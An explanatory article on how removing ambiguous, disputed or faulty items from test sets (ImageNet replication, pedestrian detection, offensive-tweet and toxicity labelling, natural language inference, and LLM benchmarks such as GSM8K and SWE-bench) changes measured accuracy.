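By the same formula, if a shift of 0.4 still applied, a model that scored 97% on the clearest photographs would score about 93% on the matched ones. The gap would be only 4 points, but the error rate would more than double, from 3% to about 7%. This is an extrapolation, since no model in the study came close to 97%.

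### Hard photographs or wrong labels

A low selection frequency could mean that the label is wrong, in which case removing the photograph would be right. Recht and colleagues therefore checked every photograph themselves and replaced the mislabeled ones, which took 33 rounds for MatchedFrequency. They report that almost all of MatchedFrequency's labels are correct at every level of selection frequency.

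The unclear photographs were still much harder for the models. On those that 40 to 60% of workers had ticked, average accuracy was about 20 points below the overall score on MatchedFrequency and 30 points below that on the original test. Accuracy on the original test's own photographs in the 40 to 60% band was also lower, at 10 to 15 points below that test's overall score.

Besides photographs with wrong labels, the researchers also rejected some that were merely hard, because they were unclear, blurry or heavily edited, or because the object was small or severely hidden. Reviewing raised the accuracy of the one model they tracked through the rounds by about 4%. So even the hardest of the three sets leaves out some kinds of photographs that phone cameras produce every day.

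Workers sometimes left a photograph unticked for reasons that had little to do with the picture. Many confused the category "nail", meaning the fastener, with fingernails. Other categories overlap so much that careful people could reasonably choose either. ImageNet has separate labels for "screen" and "monitor", and for "tusker" (any mammal with prominent tusks) and "Indian elephant". A photograph of a tusked Indian elephant has two correct labels, but a model is marked wrong if it gives the one ImageNet didn't assign. Checking the assigned label doesn't reveal this problem, because that label is correct.

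The difficult photographs may be easier for people than for the models, but the evidence is limited and comes from a different test. Recht and colleagues also rebuilt CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories, and the models' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on the new version. Nine graduate students then labelled the pictures from each version that were hardest for the models. On average, the students were 0.8 points more accurate on the new pictures.

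### Ten votes are a noisy measure

Every model did worse on MatchedFrequency than on the original test, although MatchedFrequency was supposed to be just as clear. Even Threshold0.7 was slightly harder than the original, despite a recorded selection frequency 14 points higher.

Each extra point of accuracy on the original test went with about 1.1 extra points on MatchedFrequency. This is evidence against the suspicion that models were less accurate on the new photographs because developers had spent years tuning them to the original ones. If that were the cause, newer models, which had more years of tuning behind them, should have gained less on the new photographs than on the old. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder in some way they could not identify.

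Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of the drop to the voting. They compare it to matching coins from two piles, one of rigged coins that always land heads and one of fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and picks the fair coins that landed heads every time, about one in a thousand. These coins have the same results as the rigged ones, but they will still land tails half the time in later flips.

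Photographs can also get high counts by luck. If half of all people would tick a photograph as showing its label, it has a 17% chance of getting at least seven ticks from ten workers. The Flickr pool contained many unclear photographs, so a good number were selected through lucky votes. The original photographs had already passed an earlier filter, so a high count was more likely to reflect how clearly they showed their label.

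Engstrom and colleagues work this out for a simplified case. They assume that true selection frequencies follow a Beta(*α*, *β*) curve in the pool and a Beta(*α* + 1, *β*) curve, which is shifted towards clearer photographs, in the original test. With *n* workers per photograph, the matched set is then a mixture:

share that is as clear as the original = *n* / (*n* + *α* + *β*)

With *α* = *β* = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the new set would be as clear as intended, and the other 29% would be no clearer than the unsorted pool. With 40 workers, 91% would be as clear as intended.

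To check this on the real photographs, they collected new votes from 40 workers for each one. The original photographs now averaged 85.2% and the MatchedFrequency ones 80.7%, so the MatchedFrequency photographs were less clear. The original researchers' data also supported this. When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the earlier votes per photograph instead of ten, the gap in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 points.

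They then estimated how the models would have done on new photographs that were truly as clear as the old ones. Reweighting by the 40 votes reduced the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty votes are still noisy, and modeling that noise statistically reduced the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. Some of the remaining drop may also come from the voting, because the calculation ignores that some workers tick more freely than others.

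This changes the explanation of the drop but supports the lesson about selection. Engstrom and colleagues agree that models are sensitive to selection frequency, and their correction depends on it. An unintended difference of 4.5 points in average selection frequency accounts for about 8 points of accuracy. The 14-point spread in accuracy between the three new sets still stands, because comparing them doesn't depend on matching the original. However, the recorded average selection frequencies of 85% and 93% are probably too high, because they were calculated from the same votes used to pick the photographs.

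The same selection rule, such as "keep items that seven of ten annotators accept", can therefore produce tests of different difficulty, depending on how many unclear items were in the original pool.

### Newer models and photographs with several right answers

The best models in the 2019 study date from 2018, and all of them could only choose from a fixed list of labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a recent repeat. It ran 315 models on the original test and its replication to find out how much of the drop comes from photographs with more than one correct label.

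They check as many of a model's top guesses as the photograph has valid labels. If a picture shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard, they compare the top three guesses with all three objects. The usual score would accept only the one object named in the answer key. Models lose 11 to 14 points on the usual score between the original test and the new one, but the gap is substantially smaller when all valid labels count.

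Anzaku and colleagues attribute much of the original drop in score to the new set having a larger share of photographs with several valid labels. The difference in shares looks too small to do this alone. They cite an estimate, from 1,000 photographs of each set, that 30.0% of the original photographs and 34.4% of the new ones have several valid labels. If models did equally well on each kind of photograph in both sets, the larger share could lower the score by at most 4.4 points. The rest would have to come from models more often naming a valid object other than the labelled one in the new photographs.

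Their explanation and the one based on noisy votes may overlap, since workers could be less likely to tick a photograph that shows other objects besides the named one. Either way, some of the "hard" photographs were faulty test items because their answer key counted correct answers as wrong. Accepting every valid label fixes those items and keeps the photographs in the test.

Researchers still use filtered versions of ImageNet. *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (2025) tests models that link pictures to text on both the full set and a "Cleaner" subset. It uses the subset because, by one estimate, about 20% of the original labels have problems. On the subset, it also counts any valid label as correct. Because both the photographs and the scoring differ, a reader can't tell how much of any improvement comes from leaving photographs out.

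### Ambiguous figures in street scenes

Mistakes are more dangerous in pedestrian detection than in labeling photographs, because a car that misses a pedestrian can kill. *Ambiguous Annotations*, a 2024 study of the EuroCity Persons street scenes, examined how ambiguous figures affect pedestrian detectors. Leaving highly ambiguous figures out of the training data improved a detector's precision, F1 and log-average miss rate. These measures don't include recall, so the result doesn't show that the detector finds more people.

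Leaving such figures out of the test is a separate decision that can raise an unchanged detector's score. In a related thesis, *Garbage in, Garbage out*, Scholz (2024) counted about 7.3% of the pedestrians in the dataset's validation images as ambiguous, and expected that removing highly ambiguous figures from the test would raise recall. By the overestimate formula, leaving out 7.3% of the pedestrians could raise recall by at most 7.3 points. Scholz reports that removing ambiguous data improved the log-average miss rate, mainly by reducing false alarms. Scholz wrote the thesis at Quality Match, a company that checks the quality of such annotations.

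Some of these figures are poor test items. One of Scholz's examples is a box containing a few dark pixels and no recognisable human feature. Under the benchmark's rules, published by TU Delft, a detector gets credit only if the overlap between its box and the annotator's is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. When nobody can see an outline, the annotator's box is partly a guess, and a detector can lose credit because its box differs from that guess.

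The annotation rule matters on other street scenes too. *The inconvenient truth of ground truth errors in automotive datasets* describes a driving dataset that researchers annotated three times. They removed dubious cases from one version, kept whatever a person could make out in another, and removed only clear errors from the last. Three detectors' measured performance changed depending on the version.

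A car on the road still encounters the ambiguous figures that a test can leave out. Even when annotators disagree about what the pixels show, someone either is or isn't standing there, and the car has to slow down or keep going before that is clear. Scholz also found that ambiguity rises strongly as more of a figure is hidden. Filtering out ambiguous cases therefore tends to remove people half hidden behind parked cars, who may be about to step into the road.

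## Offensive posts and sentence pairs on which annotators disagree

Whether a tweet is offensive depends on who reads it, unlike whether a half-hidden pedestrian is present. When readers disagree, no later examination can settle whether the tweet is offensive. Developers still usually test moderation software against the majority label.

### Tweets in the OffensEval test

OffensEval is a competition for software that classifies tweets as offensive or inoffensive. In the 2020 English contest, most entries had an F1 above 0.90. Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, suspected that the test contained few disputed tweets, because their own classifiers reached only about 0.75 on a collection with many of them.

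That collection holds 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US presidential election and the Black Lives Matter movement, with five human judgments each. To find hard cases, the researchers ran five versions of a classifier on 400,000 tweets, then picked equal numbers of tweets on which the versions split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. The annotators were unanimous on only 42% of the selected tweets.

To check the competition, Leonardelli and colleagues collected five new judgments for each of 1,173 tweets drawn at random from its test set. They rescored 81 of the 85 submitted systems at each level of annotator agreement, leaving out the weakest four. They also estimated how often each level occurs among the 400,000 tweets they started with.

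| Annotators' votes | Share of OffensEval sample | Estimated share of the 400,000 tweets | Systems' average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 75.6% | 68.5% | 0.915 |
| 4 to 1 | 14.8% | 19.1% | 0.817 |
| 3 to 2 | 9.6% | 12.4% | 0.656 |

With the three F1 scores weighted by the OffensEval shares, leaving out the tweets on which annotators split three to two would raise the average by about 2 points, from 0.876 to 0.899. If the three groups were the same size, leaving them out would raise it by 7 points, from 0.796 to 0.866. These figures are approximate, because averaging the groups' F1 scores does not give the exact F1 score for the combined set.

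The suspicion was only partly right. With the mix estimated for the 400,000 tweets, the systems would average about 0.864, 1 point lower than with the OffensEval mix. Their scores are high mainly because most tweets are easy to judge, and very little because hard ones are missing. Leonardelli and colleagues want test builders to add more disputed tweets so that scores don't overstate what systems can do. That would make the test harder, but its overall score would then understate how well systems do on an ordinary stream of tweets. Reporting a separate score for each level of agreement avoids both problems.

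### Most of the disputes are about offensive tweets

The effect is small on the overall score but larger on the tweets that moderators care about. An estimated 11.4% of the 400,000 tweets were offensive by majority label. Dropping tweets with a three-to-two vote would remove 39% of the offensive tweets and 9% of the inoffensive ones, or 12% of all tweets. Keeping only unanimous tweets would remove 70% of the offensive ones.

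Suppose a system catches 90% of the clearer offensive tweets and 60% of those that annotators called offensive by three votes to two. If the second group makes up 39% of the offensive tweets, leaving it out would overstate the system's sensitivity by 0.39 × 30, or about 12 points. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study of 24,000 tweets with a similar pattern. A majority of annotators called 5% of the tweets hate speech, but all of them did so for only 1.3%.

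The labels on disputed tweets are also unstable. The new majority label differed from OffensEval's official one on 75 of the 1,173 tweets, and the new annotators had split three to two on half of those 75. About a third of the labels on three-to-two tweets changed when different people voted, compared with 3 or 4% of the labels on other tweets. Some of the systems' low F1 on disputed tweets must come from the labels used to score them.

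### Scoring against individual people

A disputed tweet that stays in the test still has to be scored. Scoring against the majority label can give a system full marks for an answer that two in five readers reject. Gordon and colleagues wanted to know how many people would agree with each of a system's decisions. Counting the annotators' votes would overstate the disagreement, because people also misread questions and click the wrong button. Their method, the *disagreement deconvolution*, tries to remove these mistakes and keep the real differences of opinion.

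They applied it to 1.8 million online comments published by Jigsaw, a Google unit, each rated by 4 to 10 people as toxic or not. They define a person's *primary label* as the answer that person would give most often if asked the same question many times with no memory of earlier answers.

The first step is to estimate how often people depart from their primary label. Call that chance *p*. Someone asked the same question twice gives two different answers if exactly one of them is a slip:

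chance of contradicting oneself = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

The Jigsaw data include about 100,000 repeated judgments. Among comments that 55 to 60% of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which makes *p* about 17.6%.

The second step corrects the vote. If a share *s* of people have "toxic" as their primary label, the observed share of toxic votes consists of those who answered as usual plus those on the other side who slipped:

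observed share = *s*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *s*)*p*

Solving for *s* gives (observed share − *p*) / (1 − 2*p*). For a comment with six toxic votes out of ten, *s* is about 65%. The paper's worked example gives nearly the same split, with 54% toxic, 28% not toxic and the rest discarded as slips. The correction increases the majority's share of each vote. If the minority is no larger than the slip rate would produce, the correction removes it and the comment counts as unanimous.

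The last steps are to draw ten labels for each comment from the corrected split and score the system's single answer against all ten. A system that calls this comment toxic matches about 65% of the labels on average, which is the highest score any single answer could get.

### A perfect score that falls to 0.73

The best published system for the Jigsaw task had an AUC of 0.95 against majority labels. Gordon and colleagues scored a hypothetical system that always gives the majority label. Its AUC was 1 by the usual method and 0.734 after the deconvolution. The AUC of a real system they trained fell from 0.973 to 0.726, almost the same as the hypothetical system's. Disagreement among annotators lowered the real system's score far more than its remaining errors against the majority label did.

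The imaginary system's recall was only 0.494. So about half of the "toxic" opinions concern comments that most people consider acceptable, and a system that follows the majority labels all of those comments as not toxic.

A score of 0.734 is a ceiling only for systems that answer yes or no, though Gordon and colleagues describe it as the highest any system could reach. The AUC of a yes-or-no system is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. A system that ranked comments by the share of people who find them toxic would have a higher AUC, because it would put a comment that offends 90% of readers above one that offends 55%. The ceiling does apply to accuracy, since a moderator must either remove a comment or leave it up.

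On other tasks, they report the accuracy of always giving the majority answer. It was 62.6% for judging the credibility of news articles, 79.5% for rating adult content on web pages, 91.1% for recognising objects in small photographs, and 99.7% for working out which sense of a word a sentence uses. Disagreement therefore lowers accuracy much less on the last two tasks, although the drop of about 9 points for object recognition is still noticeable.

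The results depend on the estimate of how often annotators depart from their own usual judgment. For comments without repeated judgments, Gordon and colleagues also estimate this rate by predicting each person's answers from those of similar annotators. On the Jigsaw data, this raises the ceiling from 0.734 to 0.806. They also tested the deconvolution on 577 comments that some annotators had judged at least three times, so the primary labels were roughly known. It moved the AUC about a third of the way from the uncorrected figure to the one based on those labels. The deconvolution also gives no credit for an answer that an annotator would have accepted as a second choice.

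Every comment stays in the test, so the fall from 0.97 to 0.73 does not come from excluding cases. The usual score leaves out the minority's opinions, as with the skin photographs whose single label hid a possible melanoma. It is enough for measuring how often a system departs from the majority, but estimating how many users will object to the system's decisions requires the corrected score. Deleting disputed comments raises both scores. Gordon and colleagues criticise the practice because it removes the hardest comments and hides opinions that users still hold.

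### Sentence pairs without a majority

People expect less disagreement on some language tasks because the questions seem to be about logic. *Natural language inference*, for example, means judging whether one sentence follows from another. "Some people are performing" follows from "A guitarist is playing in a band" (*entailment*). A sentence can also conflict with the other (*contradiction*) or do neither (*neutral*).

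The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) contains 570,000 such pairs. Its builders showed photo captions to online workers, who wrote a statement of each kind for each caption. Four more people then labeled 56,951 of the pairs. A pair received an official label if at least three of the five people, including the writer, agreed. According to *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015), all five agreed on 58.3% of these pairs, and 2.0% had no majority label.

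Researchers leave that 2%, about 1,100 pairs, out of the scoring. For MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) likewise tells users to exclude pairs without a majority from standard evaluations. *Lost in Inference* (2024), which tests large language models on both collections, still excludes them.

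This exclusion can inflate measured accuracy only slightly. If a system got every remaining pair right but would have failed on all the excluded ones, the overestimate would be 2 points. With five votes and three possible labels, a pair lacks a majority only if the votes split two, two and one, so nearly all the disputed pairs stay in the test.

Other collections use stricter filters. *MSciNLI* (2024) describes pairs of sentences from scientific papers, which a program labelled using the linking phrases between the sentences. Three expert annotators then labelled 6,992 of the pairs for the test and development sets. The builders kept the 6,153 on which the experts' majority label matched the automatic one and dropped the other 12%. The experts reached no majority on only about 3% of the pairs. On the other 9%, their majority label differed from the automatic one, so the builders could have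 corrected the label and kept the pair.

### Dropping the three-to-two pairs

Elangovan and colleagues, who treat an expert as a biased coin in their work on chest X-rays, also report the accuracy of four older language models at each level of annotator agreement. The last two columns below are calculated from their results and group sizes.

| Test | Model | 3 of 5 agree | 4 of 5 agree | All agree | All pairs | Overestimate if 3-of-5 pairs are dropped |
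|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Llama 3.1 | 54% | 66% | 65% | 64% | 2 points |
| SNLI | Sonnet | 61% | 76% | 80% | 76% | 3 points |
| MultiNLI | Llama 3.1 | 55% | 68% | 75% | 70% | 3 points |
| MultiNLI | Sonnet | 61% | 78% | 89% | 82% | 4 points |

Leaving out items on which annotators disagree raises the better model's score more, because its accuracy depends more on how much annotators agree. On MultiNLI, keeping only unanimous pairs would raise Sonnet's score by 7 points. Llama 3.1 gets many SNLI pairs wrong even when all annotators agree on them, so removing the disputed pairs helps it less.

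### A hundred opinions per pair

Five votes are a crude measure of agreement. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI by collecting 100 new labels for each of 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MultiNLI. The majority label for each pair had originally received three of five votes. Annotators had to pass a test on clear examples, and the researchers mixed more of these into the work to catch careless answers.

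Some pairs turned out to cause little disagreement. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement is that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators thought the statement followed, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral, presumably because people can wear headphones in silence. Annotators remained divided on other pairs. When the caption described a person gliding with a parachute at sunrise and the statement said the person was "falling to safety", the new annotators split 50 to 50.

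The majority label changed for 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MultiNLI pairs. The relabeled pairs make up 3.8% of the full SNLI development set and 5.1% of the MultiNLI one. The new annotators had more training and may have read the statements more strictly, so the changes don't necessarily mean the original annotators were careless.

Nie and colleagues then sorted the pairs by how much each pair's 100 labels varied and tested several language models of the time, including BERT and RoBERTa. Accuracy was about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement and about 50% on those with the least, where the models did little better than a program that always gives the most common label. Nie and colleagues doubt that trying to improve scores on the low-agreement pairs is useful, and suggest instead comparing a model's probabilities with the full spread of human answers.

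But their results also give a reason to keep the disputed pairs and improve the labels. They asked a separate group of annotators for another 100 labels on each of 200 MultiNLI pairs. The majority of this group matched the original five-vote label 66% of the time, while the best model matched it 67% of the time over all the selected MultiNLI pairs. By that standard, the model appears to be as good as people. Against the labels from the first 100 new votes, the group scored 86% and the model 64%, a gap of about 22 points that the poor original labels had hidden.

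The comparison somewhat favours the people, because both groups had the same training and a majority of 100 is steadier than one person. Still, it shows that many pairs that five annotators could not settle have an answer that most people will give again. For those pairs, collecting more votes is better than deleting them. But for the 14% on which the majorities of two groups of 100 disagreed, no practical number of votes is likely to produce a stable answer.

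### Disputed comments and a 2026 model

Newer models still make more mistakes where people disagree. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments were sexist, and disagreed on 34.1% of them. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller Arabic models they had trained for the task. The three models were wrong on 30 to 45% of the disputed comments and on 9 to 23% of the unanimous ones.

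Annotators disagreed on between a quarter and a third of the comments in each test set. Leaving these comments out would raise accuracy by 2 to 10 points, depending on the model and the dialect. An earlier collection of Algerian comments also left out disputed cases, including only comments on which all three annotators agreed. The effect is probably smaller on an ordinary stream of comments, because Bazaid and Zubiaga deliberately selected more comments that a program had marked as sexist.

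The models also make different mistakes, which the overall scores do not show. GPT-5.6 Terra usually flagged comments that only one of the three annotators found sexist. The smaller models more often missed comments that two of the three had called sexist. When the annotators were unanimous, GPT-5.6 Terra caught 93% of the sexist comments but also flagged about a fifth of those that nobody found sexist.

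Many of the model's false alarms concerned religious advice about women's dress or behaviour. The researchers examined 35 such comments, and all three annotators had judged 23 of them not sexist. An outside reader might agree with the model on some of these. Each panel consisted of two men and one woman, all aged 20 to 31, so a unanimous label shows only that three young people agreed.

One could defend leaving disputed comments out of a test if the software passed them to a human moderator. Test builders can identify these comments only because several people have already read them. The software would have to recognise them on its own, and none of these models could do so reliably. When Bazaid and Zubiaga used the models' own uncertainty to separate disputed comments from unanimous ones, the AUC was between 0.54 and 0.67, where guessing gives 0.5. A simple word-counting program reached about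 0.6. Leonardelli and colleagues had also failed to train a classifier that could tell disputed tweets from clear ones.

### Exclusions that the model makes

Bazaid and Zubiaga also had to leave out comments for which a model gave unusable replies. They asked Fanar, an Arabic language model, how many of the three annotators had called each comment sexist. For 958 of 1,347 comments it gave a number above three, so the researchers could score only the other 389. Those 389 were easier than the rest. When the researchers asked Fanar a yes-or-no question instead, its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments, was 0.619 on all the comments and 0.691 on those 389. Scoring only the comments with a usable reply would thus have raised macro-F1 by about 0.07. The researchers marked the affected score as not comparable with the others.

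Test statements can also be filtered by model confidence. In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could tell political statements from non-political ones in British television debates. GPT-4o had a macro-F1 of 0.712 on 800 statements that a group of models was confident about, and 0.570 on 200 that the group was unsure about. Leaving out the 200 uncertain statements raises GPT-4o's overall score from 0.683 to 0.712.

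The human annotators agreed poorly with one another on both groups of statements, and only slightly better on the ones the models were confident about, so the filter isn't a substitute for human agreement. The size of the effect also depends on the researchers' decision to make a fifth of the sample uncertain.

### Noise or signal

Researchers have long argued about what to do with items like these. Leonardelli and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal by Beigman Klebanov and Beigman to remove hard cases from training data. On this view, the labels of hard cases are close to random, so a system trained on them learns noise and may get worse at easy cases. In 2014 the same two researchers reported this decline on easy cases in a word-classification task.

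The tweet experiments support their advice about training. A classifier trained on 900 tweets that annotators labeled unanimously had an F1 of 0.746. Adding 900 tweets on which annotators split three to two doubled the training data but lowered F1 to 0.723.

But the labels of disputed tweets did carry some information. When Leonardelli and colleagues trained a classifier only on tweets that had split annotators three to two, its F1 was 0.639, compared with 0.505 when they replaced the labels with random ones. Even if removing hard cases improves training, that doesn't justify removing them from the test.

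The opposing view is that much of the disagreement reflects real differences in people's judgments and is worth measuring. Nie and colleagues recount that in 2019 Pavlick and Kwiatkowski had 50 people rate each inference pair in a set and found that the disagreements were reproducible. If these had been random errors, more ratings should have produced a single answer. Bazaid and Zubiaga cite Plank, who in 2022 named the phenomenon "human label variation" and argued that it affects how researchers should collect data, train models and evaluate them.

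The Arabic comments allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement is noise. Annotators judged 96 of the comments again in a later session and contradicted their earlier answers 6.6% of the time on average. If the three annotators of a dialect had no lasting differences of opinion, each would have the same chance *p* of giving the less common answer on any given comment. One person's two answers would then differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), and three people would fail to agree with probability 3*p*(1 − *p*). The second probability is always one and a half times the first, so the annotators should have split on about 10% of the comments, but they split on 34%. Unless people remembered their first answers, most of the disagreement came from stable differences between them.

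Test builders can fix one cause of disagreement. Leonardelli and colleagues found that many tweets that split annotators three to two refer to an earlier message the annotators could not see. In one, the writer wishes somebody had thrown "this clowns bike" off a bridge. A moderator on the platform could read the whole exchange. These tweets are closer to faulty test items than to ambiguous ones, and showing annotators the exchange would fix them, provided the software is given it too.

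To account for stable differences between annotators, some researchers now train models to predict each person's answers separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such methods on 46 collections of ratings. The methods were worse at predicting people who disagreed more with everyone else, but the number of ratings a person had supplied made no clear difference. So even when every opinion stays in the data, the average score can look good while the models do worst for the people whose views a majority label would have discarded.

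## Removing faulty questions from language-model benchmarks

People can also disagree about a test question because the question itself is faulty, and public benchmarks for language models contain many faulty questions. These keep even a perfect system from scoring 100%, which can hide real failures. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 50 of a test's 1,000 questions. A system that never makes a mistake scores 95%, and one that gets 20 of the sound questions wrong scores 93%. Researchers who know about the errors in the key may blame them for both shortfalls and move on to a harder test without noticing the 20 real mistakes.

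### Fifteen benchmarks that looked solved

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, looked for such mistakes in 15 older benchmarks on which models already did well. They took random samples from many of the larger ones, for a total of 3,662 questions.

The researchers gave each question to several leading models and then read every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected the answer key where only the key was wrong, and removed questions that were contradictory, ambiguous or incomplete. For the questions about photographs, they wrote all the answers themselves, because that benchmark had ten crowd workers' answers per question instead of a single key.

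| Type of question | Benchmarks | Questions | Removed | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6 | 1,312 | 76 | 7 |
| Logic | 3 | 600 | 9 | 0 |
| Reading tables | 1 | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 750 | 193 | 16 |
| Common sense | 1 | 200 | 5 | 0 |
| Photographs | 1 | 600 | 352 | – |

Excluding the photographs, they removed 10% of the questions and corrected the key for fewer than 1%. One of the removed questions puts cows in ten stalls and then divides more cows among "the twenty stalls". Another is about a curve whose equations are missing. One of the wrong keys gave 2 as the answer to a puzzle that states there are 14 bags of cookies and asks how many bags there are.

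The judgments of Vendrow and colleagues hold up well in mathematics. Another team's experts had reviewed 100 of the same high-school questions, and the two teams agreed on 99. Vendrow and colleagues attribute the one disagreement to a mistake by one of the other team's experts. They removed far more questions about reading passages and photographs, where ambiguity is harder to judge.

The search method misses some faulty questions, as Vendrow and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't inspect a question if every model gave the answer in the key, so an ambiguous question that all the models read the same way stayed in the benchmark. The method can also err in the models' favour. It selects only questions that at least one model failed, so a reviewer who is too quick to call questions ambiguous will mostly delete models' mistakes.

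### The mistakes that remained

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, the models averaged 10.1 errors on the original 300 questions and 5.2 on the 274 that remained. About half of their apparent errors therefore came from faulty questions. On SVAMP, which has simpler word problems, the average fell from 18.8 to 4.3.

Cleaning made little difference on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Average errors fell only from 16.6 to 15.0, so about 90% of the errors were real. In one question, someone stirs coffee with a pen, which turns out to be a bad idea because "it got full of ink". Most of the models said "it" was the pen rather than the coffee.

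Every model made at least one mistake on the 15 cleaned benchmarks. Average error rates ranged from 0.75% for the best model, OpenAI's o1 at its highest setting, to 11.09% for the worst. These models date from January 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

Because every remaining error was the model's own, Vendrow and colleagues could look for patterns. When asked which of two events happened second, three models almost always named the first, and each failed more than 85% of new questions of the same form. An early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly divided 4,422 students by 6 seats per bus to get exactly 737 buses, then rounded up to 738. It made this mistake on 20% of similar problems whose answer was a prime number. Had dozens of faulty questions remained, researchers could easily have dismissed either mistake as an error in the answer key.

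Models often gave the expected answer even when a question was faulty. On GSM8K, Vendrow and colleagues removed 26 questions and corrected the answer key for another, but the models' average number of errors fell by only 4.9. The models had therefore given the expected answer to about 22 of the 27 on average. They may have sensibly guessed what the writer meant, or seen the answers in training, since the benchmark is public.

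Vendrow and colleagues count a model as reliable if it always, or nearly always, answers clear and well-defined questions correctly. They were right to remove unclear questions for that purpose. But one of the removed questions asks whether a baby in a photograph is wearing socks, which the photograph doesn't show. A person could easily ask that, and the correct reply is that there is no way to tell. A model that confidently answers "yes" makes an error that the cleaned benchmark can't detect.

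### Screening SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and begins with an *issue*, a user's report of a bug or request for a change. The model gets the issue and the code as it was at the time, and has to resolve the issue by writing a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. Hidden tests then check the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue, while others check that nothing else has broken. The full benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, according to *UTBoost* (2025).

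Programmers wrote those hidden tests to check one particular fix, so the tests can reject other good fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example in which a user reports that a function ignores one of its settings and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" A patch passes the hidden test only if it makes the program show a warning with the exact wording that the project's programmers chose in a later discussion, which the model can't see.

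OpenAI hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers independently rated each task from 0 to 3 on whether the description was too vague and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings on each criterion and discarded the task if either was 2 or higher. It also discarded tasks with other serious problems.

For 38.3% of the tasks, at least one developer flagged the task as too vague, and for 61.1%, at least one flagged the tests as unfair. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks in total and built SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500, from the rest. It included as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour, then chose the others at random.

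The rule was deliberately strict, and OpenAI calls it "likely to be overzealous". If each of three developers wrongly flagged 10% of the sound tasks, together they would flag 27% of them.

GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had solved 16% of the original benchmark and solved 33.2% of the new one. By the formula for full accuracy, it must have solved roughly 8% of the discarded tasks, so not all of those were impossible. (This assumes that the 500 tasks represent everything that passed the screening.)

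OpenAI argues that the score didn't rise merely because the new set is easier. The developers had also estimated how long each fix would take, and scores rose even among tasks with similar estimates. This is good evidence that the screening did more than remove long tasks. But the developers estimated times as if each task had no problems, so a ten-minute fix got the same estimate even if its description was vague. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of removing unfair tests from that of removing vague requests.

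### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9% and was rising slowly. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix or that checked for features missing from the task description.

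That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no system could pass those tasks fairly, one that solved all the others would score about 84%, barely above the best score at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, had estimated that only 5 to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

Some models were passing tasks that should have been nearly impossible, and GPT-5.2 solved 31 of them. In one, the tests required a setting named "edit_only" that the description did not mention. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from the published release notes of a later version. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce descriptions or fixes from memory. A test with an unstated requirement therefore favours models that have already seen the answer over those that have not. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

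It later withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers found 249.

The best model nevertheless passed 587 of the 731 tasks (80.3%). Only 531 tasks were sound by the first count and 482 by the second, so the model must have passed at least 56 or 105 broken tasks, respectively. Some broken tasks had tests so lax that an incomplete fix could pass, but lax tests were the main fault in only about 30 tasks by the first count and 69 by the second. The model must therefore have passed some tasks with other faults by inferring or remembering what the description left out. Deleting broken tasks can lower a model's score as well as raise it.

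The 2024 screening focused on tests that reject good patches. Developers who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could report it only in a free-text comment. Researchers have since looked for such tests. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) cites a finding from *UTBoost* that models can pass 5.3% of the Verified tasks without fixing the reported problem. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. If screening removes only the tasks whose tests reject good patches, wrong patches can still pass the remaining tests, and scores can end up too high.

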